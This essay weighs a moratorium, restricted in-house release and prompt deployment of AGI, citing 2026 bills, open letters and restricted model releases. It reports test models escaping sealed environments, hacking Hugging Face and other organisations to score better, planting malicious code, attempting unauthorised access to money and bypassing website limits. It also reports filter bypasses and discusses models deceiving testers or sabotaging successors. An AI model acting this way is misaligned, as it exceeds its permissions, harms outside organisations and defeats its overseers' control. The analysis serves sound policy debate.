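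The argument that someone worse will build AGI if a careful company doesn't makes stopping even harder. New evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought is a reason for everyone to stop, but also a reason to want the most careful company in the lead. Pachocki's argument about defence has the same problem, because a company needs a powerful AI of its own more urgently as other people's AI becomes more dangerous. Someone who reasons this way could keep building however dangerous AI becomes.

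A better test is whether the careful company's systems are safer than its rivals'. If its systems escape control about as often, or hide their reasoning about as well, the company loses its main reason for competing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also had incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. The lower severity supports his case only if it came from better methods and not from luck. Embedded evaluators could help to establish this by comparing incidents across companies. Competing companies would also have to say beforehand what result would make them stop, because a company that decides afterwards can always find a reason to continue.

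## The case for a moratorium until safety is shown

Supporters of a moratorium want governments to impose it, rather than let AI companies decide for themselves when to stop. Developers would have to show that AGI was safe before building it, not just before selling it.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he writes that developers can train an AI to say some things and avoid others, but have no method, even in theory, of making it reliably care about what people value. A psychopath can likewise know how to behave, and do so when it suits him, without caring. Aguirre adds that engineers have to understand aircraft better to build a better one, but developers can build a more powerful AI without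 understanding it any better.

He sees four ways for the race to AGI to end: somebody stops it, by agreement or by force; one competitor wins and stops the others; the competitors destroy each other's ability to continue; or several of them carry on until they have superintelligence. He thinks only an agreed halt would end well. He expects the last three outcomes to lead to war or to AI taking control, because a government that saw a rival about to win would have every reason to attack. An AGI would threaten the rival's enemies even if the rival could control it, and would threaten everyone if the rival couldn't.

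The list leaves out some milder outcomes. AGI might give its first owner only a modest advantage, or progress might slow before anyone gets that far. No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI laboratory, even after OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived. But Aguirre's argument requires only that the risk of war be high enough that people would rather stop than take it.

In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, basing their case partly on AI companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sanders's office, says Meta once promised to "stop development" of AI it could not operate safely. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar promises, and Sanders's office accuses all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep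 them. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused some of its training that summer, but OpenAI alone decided when to pause and for how long. Casar said that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

### Why supporters would stop development too

Models can do harm before anyone sells them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, the first in April. One of them put malicious code into a software repository and also tried, without authorisation, to get at money.

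A company barred from selling a model could still use it to design a stronger one. This worries campaigners more than anything customers might do, because the public would see nothing until the process was well advanced. If Aguirre is right that no existing institution could house an AGI without inviting an attack, a laboratory that keeps its AGI to itself is no safer than one that sells it.

Stopping development is a much blunter measure, since it also prevents harmless research. The Frontier Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, attempts something narrower. It would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers every stage, but somebody has to recognise the danger first, which might not be possible if the model hides its faults.

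### What the main proposals would forbid

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition that would last until certain conditions were met, rather than for a fixed period.

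Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went furthest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes their plan as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that countries should be willing to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules.

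Aguirre would forbid AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, but allow AI tools that lack at least one of these qualities. He would do this mainly by limiting computing power to 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.

The Sanders and Casar bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and after it ends companies would need a charter to build or sell them. Companies would also have to file plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

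| Proposal | What it forbids | Who enforces it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories did not act quickly | At least six months, spent on shared safety rules that outsiders audit |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
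| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Advanced AI, large unmonitored collections of chips and research into better algorithms | States under a treaty, by force if necessary | No fixed date |
| Aguirre (2025) | AI that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent at once | National governments, then an international agreement | No fixed date |
| Sanders and Casar (2026) | Superintelligence and its "precursors"; for a time, all training above 10²⁵ operations | A new US Department of Artificial Intelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years | The pause ends when the department has staff and rules; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |

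Not all of these proposals would stop AGI. The Statement on Superintelligence would let a company build and sell an AGI that fell short of superintelligence. The pause letter, Aguirre, and Yudkowsky and Soares all call for intervening earlier. It is less clear whether the bill would stop AGI. In early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which describes AGI. According to Stan, the text they introduced three weeks later covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, so the bill might well ban the AGI that OpenAI was founded to build.

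The list of precursors is broader still. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six traits, any one of which would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even internally. They include the ability to automate AI research, to deceive people and to help design biological weapons. Because the sponsors say that today's models can already automate research, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw them. It also objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which can be prosecuted before a weapon is used. The comparison is fair for the most dangerous abilities, but an AI that can deceive people is far less dangerous than a nuclear weapon, and many harmless products could probably deceive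 people.

In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement until people had better control of it. The bill would leave most current products alone and focus on work companies do in private. It is closer to a moratorium until safety is shown than the permanent ban is.

### The open letters of 2026

The 2023 letter relied on laboratories agreeing to stop, and no major laboratory did. Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, announced a new AI company that July.

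*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for less than a moratorium. It called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a collective slowdown, in case the world needed "the option to buy time". The employees who signed it included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. It had 1,171 signatories at first, and the Future of Life Institute later counted more than 1,300. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

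The letter is therefore weak evidence that people inside the companies support a moratorium. It is better evidence that no company can slow down alone, since many of the people in charge signed a statement saying so. Some employees do want more. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the Sanders and Casar bill.

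Later statements focused on AI that improves itself. In *Statement* (2026), Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, responded to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models. He wanted pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. In November, the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic had been willing to discuss a coordinated slowdown, but that had not satisfied campaigners who wanted it to stop first.

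### Checking that everyone has stopped

The most common objection to a halt is that governments could not enforce it. This objection would disappear if every country could be sure that the others had stopped, so it concerns the feasibility of a halt rather than its merits.

Supporters usually propose to monitor computing power, because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. How easily inspectors could detect a violation depends on the limit. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. To reach 10²⁵ operations in three months, a developer would need about 3,200 of these chips. With cooling, they would use around 4.5 megawatts, no more than some factories use. Reaching Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ in the same time would take 320,000 chips and about 450 megawatts, the output of a good-sized power station.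 Inspectors might find the larger project from satellite pictures and electricity records, but they could easily miss the smaller one. The eight-chip limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would prevent far more, since eight chips would need about a century to reach even 10²⁵ operations, but enforcing it would require tracking very small numbers of chips.

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit on computing power ineffective. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could do with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations what once took 10²⁵. This is a good reason to ban research into algorithms too. But inspectors would find that research much harder to track than chips, and a government that tried to police it would have to interfere with much of ordinary computer science.

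Control over the supply of chips may also weaken. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The Center for AI Safety cites a report that China was beginning large-scale production of one type of chipmaking machine, in a market that the Dutch company ASML dominates. If China can make more of its own chips, a treaty would depend more on its consent.

Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty did not require much trust, since each side sent inspectors to the other's missile sites. But unlike missiles, which have one purpose, the same chips can train an AGI or run a hospital's software, so inspectors would have to know what a data centre was doing as well as how many chips it had.

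A government might also sign a treaty and carry on in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. An exemption for armed forces would make this worse by moving the work from companies to programmes that the public knows even less about. Supporters can reply that a halt doesn't have to be perfect, since a secret project with 320 chips instead of 3,200 would take two and a half years to do three months' work. This reply holds as long as people elsewhere use the extra time well. But a halt also makes cheating more rewarding, because a country that cheats while everybody else has stopped gets a lead it could not have won in an open race.

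The American government currently opposes a moratorium. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected both a pause and new global controls, while Britain's foreign secretary promised to seek one set of global standards. Cappelletti considers the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass Congress.

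The bill would start the American pause without waiting for China, and Casar acknowledged that some people object to this. Aguirre's view of the race supports their objection, since he thinks no participant can stop while another is committed to continuing. But Trump said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, the United States could pause for a while and still be ahead when it resumed, though it would have to know how large its lead was.

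### Whether a halt would be a good idea

Other objections would apply even if governments could enforce a halt perfectly. Bostrom's main one is that people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

Pachocki argued that defence requires powerful AI, but added, in a passage that Willison quoted, that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument is partly about whether a halt by all countries is feasible. If some countries ignored a halt, the others might lack the AI to defend themselves. If every country stopped, there would be fewer new threats, although criminals could still misuse existing models.

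People who would accept a short halt may still fear a permanent one. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies to only one country. His objection to the permanent ban is sound, because a law that still banned a system after it was shown to be safe would no longer be the kind of safety measure most supporters defend. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose treaty has no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

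A temporary halt could also last longer than intended. Under the bill, the pause continues until a new department has its staff and rules. A government that disliked AI could prolong it by not hiring anyone, and one that liked AI could end it quickly with weak rules, whether or not AI had become safer.

Some temporary bans do end. In 1974, biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and decided that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Their task was easier because few laboratories were involved and nobody was selling products yet. With so much money at stake in AI, I expect companies would constantly push to resume, which makes an early end at least as likely as a permanent ban.

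Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and a pause can go wrong in several ways. A voluntary pause stops the careful companies and lets the others catch up. A pause with a fixed end date encourages companies to stockpile chips for the day it ends, which creates an overhang of computing power. As Kaplan warned, a limit on only one stage of training may shift effort to another. And a ban on possessing dangerous models could stop safety researchers from studying them, unless the law exempted those researchers.

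These are objections to particular designs, and a better law could avoid most of them. Governments could make the halt compulsory, tie its end to evidence and control the supply of chips. But solving one problem can make another worse. For example, if the law lets companies keep dangerous models for safety research, they can describe almost any work as that, and inspectors would have to judge whether they were being honest.

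A halt can also come at the wrong time. Bostrom argues that in many of the cases he considers, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Researchers would then use the pause to study the system they were worried about instead of a weaker one. Supporters of a moratorium would answer that an AGI can escape from a laboratory before it is deployed, and that companies that have raced to build one are unlikely to stop at the last moment. Bostrom's pause would also leave the developer with an AGI that nobody else could use.

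## The case for keeping the strongest systems in-house or restricted

Bostrom would keep an AGI inside the company only for a short pause before full deployment. Others accept that companies will build very strong systems, but would keep them in-house much longer or let only vetted customers use them. A company can do this alone, without a treaty, and research can continue. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI restricted some of their models this way.

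### Why limit who can use a model

A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot vet each one, and some will be criminals. It can vet a few hundred organisations, require them to secure their accounts and cut off any that misbehave. If each organisation had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting a malicious person gain access, there would be about an 18% chance each year that at least one of 200 organisations did so. With 200,000 organisations, it would happen about 200 times a year. The protection depends on keeping the group small, which gets harder as the model becomes more useful.

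Restriction also gives defenders time to prepare. A model that finds software flaws can help both sides, but an attacker can use a flaw at once, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. Defenders who get the model first can fix many of the flaws before attackers start looking. The advantage would be smaller in biology. The Center for AI Safety points out that even if AI helped scientists develop a vaccine against a deliberately released pathogen, many people would die before the vaccine reached them.

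A company that holds a model back can also study the model it is worried about, instead of guessing from a weaker one. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found weaknesses in web browsers but did not turn them into a complete attack by itself. Its successor, Astra, did, which nobody could have confirmed by studying Sol. But testers may learn less than they hope if a model detects that it is probably being tested, and a few dozen security teams will not discover how the model affects schools or lonely people.

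A developer can still earn money from a restricted model. Anthropic charged the vetted users of Claude Mythos Preview four to five times as much per token as OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The restricted releases of 2026

| Model | Restricted from | Who could use it | Who set the limit | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic added about 150 more in June |
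| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small number of trusted partners, then nobody from 12 June | Anthropic, then the US government | Some US organisations regained access after government approval on 26 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June, three days after its public release | Nobody | The US government, by a binding order | Back on public sale on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 companies | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Public release on 9 July |
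| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Businesses first, with testers getting its most advanced cyber abilities | OpenAI | Wider release, with advanced cyber abilities still restricted |

Anthropic gave its partners in a programme called Project Glasswing access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software. Fortune reported that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

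According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and defenders were now having more trouble checking, reporting and fixing flaws than finding them. The 150 new organisations, in more than 15 countries, included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

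The restriction had drawbacks too. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its cybersecurity ability comes from its general skill with software. Anthropic withheld it from hackers, but also from scientists and small businesses that had no interest in hacking. The company expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need tools this strong to defend themselves.

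The head start was also short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which rivalled Mythos Preview on one test of cyber ability, went on public sale three months after Mythos Preview appeared. Sol had safeguards, so its release was not quite what Anthropic had feared. Still, restricting access delays wider availability by only months, and it most helps defenders who can use that time.

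### What the US government asked for

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later, it released such a model. Either the safeguards were almost finished when Anthropic made the statement, or its standard for release was lower than the statement implied.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Trusted Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the public got Fable 5, which has filters that block dangerous requests and many harmless ones that look similar. This restricts particular abilities and leaves the rest of the model open to everyone, but it depends on how well the filters work.

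On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order, so Anthropic's account is the main evidence of what the order required.

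The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that one narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that no developer could release a new model under that standard. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

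Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards.

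OpenAI's case was different because the government asked before the launch and did not issue an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company. The request came from the White House's cyber and science offices while the administration was working out how to test new models. According to Fortune, an executive order earlier that month had called for a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government up to 30 days' early access. OpenAI agreed, but it had just seen a competitor's models go offline, which gave it good reason to comply.

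OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the developers and cyber defenders who need them. The public release came 13 days after the preview began. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that, in testing before release, the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to find general ways around the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. That is a useful result, even though a few weeks is too short to study everything a new model might do.

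### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two relevant levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, in "Path to Astra", it confirmed that Astra had reached that level but said the model was safe enough to release.

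OpenAI relied on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and checks on suspicious accounts were meant to catch what the model let through. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI expected these safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

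OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after first saying it could not rule out the highest danger rating. The rating led to stronger safeguards and limits on some cyber work, but it did not keep Astra in-house. A company can reasonably decide that a dangerous ability is safe behind good protections, but OpenAI set the threshold, judged the protections and sold the product, and outsiders had little time to check its judgement.

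### Employees who doubt that release is possible

Mills reported on 24 November 2026 that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating a much longer restriction, under which the companies would stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Outsiders could still benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Some insiders thought the control problems could be solved, while others were not convinced.

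One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still to come and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company promised to keep its next model in-house or said what evidence would lead it to do so.

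The employees' worry is a better argument against training such models than for keeping them in-house. Restricting access keeps a model away from criminals, but a model that can deceive its testers can also deceive the staff who use it every day. Anthropic conceded to Mills that a model is not safe just because it is internal.

### A laboratory is not a safe place by default

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. They also broke into other companies' systems and compromised data belonging to a customer of another firm. Nobody had told them to do this. The Center for AI Safety says the damage seems to have been limited.

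Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed days later that it was responsible, and according to Fortune it did not know about the hack until a week after it happened. A company that takes a week to discover a break-in by its own models is in a poor position to assure the public that an internal model is under control.

Sol was also on public sale that month, with the safeguards that OpenAI had reduced for the test still in place. Laboratories will often have to run models in their most dangerous form to find out how dangerous they are. An internal model can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders than the version on sale.

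Besides the two-week training pause, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and expanded its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the monitoring had concentrated on the uses OpenAI considered riskiest. It now covers all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models as strong as Sol can use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also isolated its experiments more strictly. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and research requires this extra computing for safety even if the model is never sold.

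Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found the break-ins at three organisations, PBS reported at the end of July. The models involved had been running without their normal cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic paused some training and moved teams onto security work until they met set requirements.

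A second review, in October, found problems outside hacking tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, in tests and in Anthropic's own use of the model. Some of the sites belonged to the US government.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic described the impact of the actions as minimal but cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

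Supporters of in-house use can answer that these were failures of ordinary security, which companies have begun to fix. None of the known incidents caused a catastrophe, and they led to stricter rules. But the Center for AI Safety expects reliable containment to take years of work on computer security, while AI improves much faster. If so, more escapes are likely unless companies slow down. An AGI would also be harder to contain than the models that have escaped.

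### Secrecy, theft and power

METR objects that companies that keep models in-house may expose the public to risk without the public's knowledge or consent. Secrecy also prevents people from preparing. People who know that AI can produce a photograph of anything can be more suspicious of photographs, but a secret image generator would make it easier for anyone with access to fool people. METR therefore wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for handling them, and wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. It accepts that some details should stay secret for security reasons.

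Disclosure by the company may not be enough. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, in which investigators would examine whether the agents had tried to deceive anyone and whether particular training had caused their behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Investigators would need deep access to the company, and a company that has promised to let nobody use its model may be reluctant to grant that access.

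A model's weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. Holding a model back may make it a more attractive target, because a foreign government or a criminal cannot buy access to something similar. METR recommends securing a model's weights before developing a stronger model. Under that rule, a company with weak security would have to stop developing stronger models even if it had no plans to sell them.

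*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced AI systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that make them. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive. A company that can replace them with its own AI can speed up its research, out of sight of competitors and regulators, and use the results to win the race to AGI. The company may decide that this advantage is worth more than selling the model.

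A misaligned AI that helps build its successors could influence how they are trained, or sabotage the tests meant to detect their faults. Restricting customer access would not prevent this. If AI doubled the speed of research, a company that held a model back for a year would have made two years of progress at the normal pace by the time it released the model, and the public would know only the older model. OpenAI already measures how well its models can help build better ones, and the Center for AI Safety reports that GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on that index.

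Jeremy Howard has suggested that the leading laboratory let everyone else use its best model but stop using it for its own frontier research. This is almost the reverse of in-house deployment. It would spread the model's benefits but leave it open to misuse. A stricter policy could allow few outside users and also bar the laboratory from using the model to develop successors. The laboratory would then have little to gain from building the model, which may be why no company has proposed this.

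Whoever controls access also gains power over everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July that it seemed dangerous to believe that safety required "an extreme concentration of power". He was defending wide access to AI, which suits Meta, but Apollo Research also worries that a company could gain enormous power out of public view. Even under Glasswing, which exists to protect the public, Anthropic chose which companies could repair their software first. Published criteria and an independent body to select the users would make the choice fairer, but the excluded companies would be no safer.

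### Laws that start at the market

Regulators may have no say over a model that its developer never sells. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to companies that place AI on the European market or put it into service there. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. This is sensible for a university or a small company, which would otherwise face a regulator before every experiment. But a frontier developer could keep a model for its own researchers indefinitely and say the model was still at the research stage. Article 2(6) also exempts AI that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company might argue that this covers an AI used only for AI research.

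Internal use is not automatically exempt from the EU AI Act, because a developer can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use. The Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to deal with serious risks from developing them as well as from selling them. But a company normally becomes the "provider" of such a model by placing it on the market, and the Act's definition of own use refers to use within the EU, so a model used only inside an office in San Francisco could fall outside both provisions.

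The boundary is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI intended the exercise as a sealed test, which sounds like exempt research, but the agents acted on real companies' systems. The agents ran on two models, one that OpenAI sold to the public that month and one that it never released, so the market rule could treat the two models differently even though both were used in the same attack.

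Other laws cover more of what companies do with their models internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, so a company can avoid this duty by not releasing the model. But the law also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also applied inside Anthropic, because export controls can restrict who has access to a technology even if nobody is selling it. That order restricted access by foreigners, though, so it would not have stopped American employees from using Mythos 5 to build its successor.

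## The case for prompt deployment under ordinary rules

Supporters of prompt deployment would let companies sell AI, including AGI, once it is useful, under the kinds of rules that cover cars, banks and software. The restrictions of 2026 relied on a company or a government to examine a model and decide whether the public should have it, which these supporters think is the wrong way to make AI safe. In their view, nobody can prove beforehand that such a general tool is safe, and a government that insists on proof will delay the benefits of AI without preventing much harm.

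Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. They support regulation that focuses on how people use AI in each industry.

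### How slowly use spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products built with them, and people's use of those products. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. Development also takes longer when the work is dangerous. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to limit how much each version could learn on real roads.

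Unreliable AI also spreads slowly. In a keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan reported tests of models that three frontier companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A business can use the first agent for the tasks it handles well, but cannot use the second for anything important without supervision.

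If Narayanan is right, an AGI's release date matters less than it seems. A hospital would try the system on minor tasks first and find many of its faults before trusting it with patients.

Critics reply that people have taken up AI quickly. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that computers cost far more and that many people use AI for only a few hours. This was a fair answer in 2025, but by mid-2026 Anthropic alone had hundreds of millions of users, by its own account, and Claude was writing most of the company's code. AI development, the industry that matters most to anyone who fears self-improving AI, has adopted AI very quickly.

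Criminals can also adopt AI faster than hospitals can. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in most jobs, but it offers little protection against misuse or an AI that escapes from its developer.

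### Harm that depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety by examining the model. Suppose a criminal uses AI to trick an employee into revealing a password. The AI might read the employee's public posts, pick out personal details and write a persuasive email. Each task is harmless by itself, and the request to write the email doesn't show whether the sender works in marketing or fraud. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

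Supporters of prompt deployment would rather strengthen defenses where attacks occur. Email filters and secure browsers stop fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* records the opposing view that some outputs are harmful in themselves, and that developers can prevent them most efficiently while building the model. Working instructions for a nerve agent would be an example. AI agents also weaken the argument from context. In the stolen password example, a criminal joins the steps together, but a model like Astra can join the steps of a cyberattack by itself. A model that plans a whole attack has much more of the context, so testers can learn something important by checking whether it will carry one out.

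Misalignment can cause harm even when the user has no bad intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole the paperclips or ignored traffic laws, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also argue that a company would give an AI important work only after it had behaved well in less important work.

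The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this argument. OpenAI deactivated one of the two models involved, but it was slow to notice the attack and kept the other on sale. The argument also assumes that a dangerous AI will reveal its faults while it has little power, which Yudkowsky and Karnofsky doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

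They illustrate what they mean by "speculative" with an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements ruled out an impact. Research might likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. But measuring the asteroid did not make it more dangerous. If people can learn whether an AGI is safe only by releasing it, they may learn too late. The comparison therefore supports doing the research before release.

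### Resilience instead of withholding

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative to holding AI back is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their products, paid people to report flaws and released fixes faster, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Researchers also published tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders came to rely on them.

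In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that withholding AI is a fragile defence. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. A leak or a cheaper training method could then give people dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared to stop them. They also note that the US government restricted encryption software in the 1990s because it might help criminals. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

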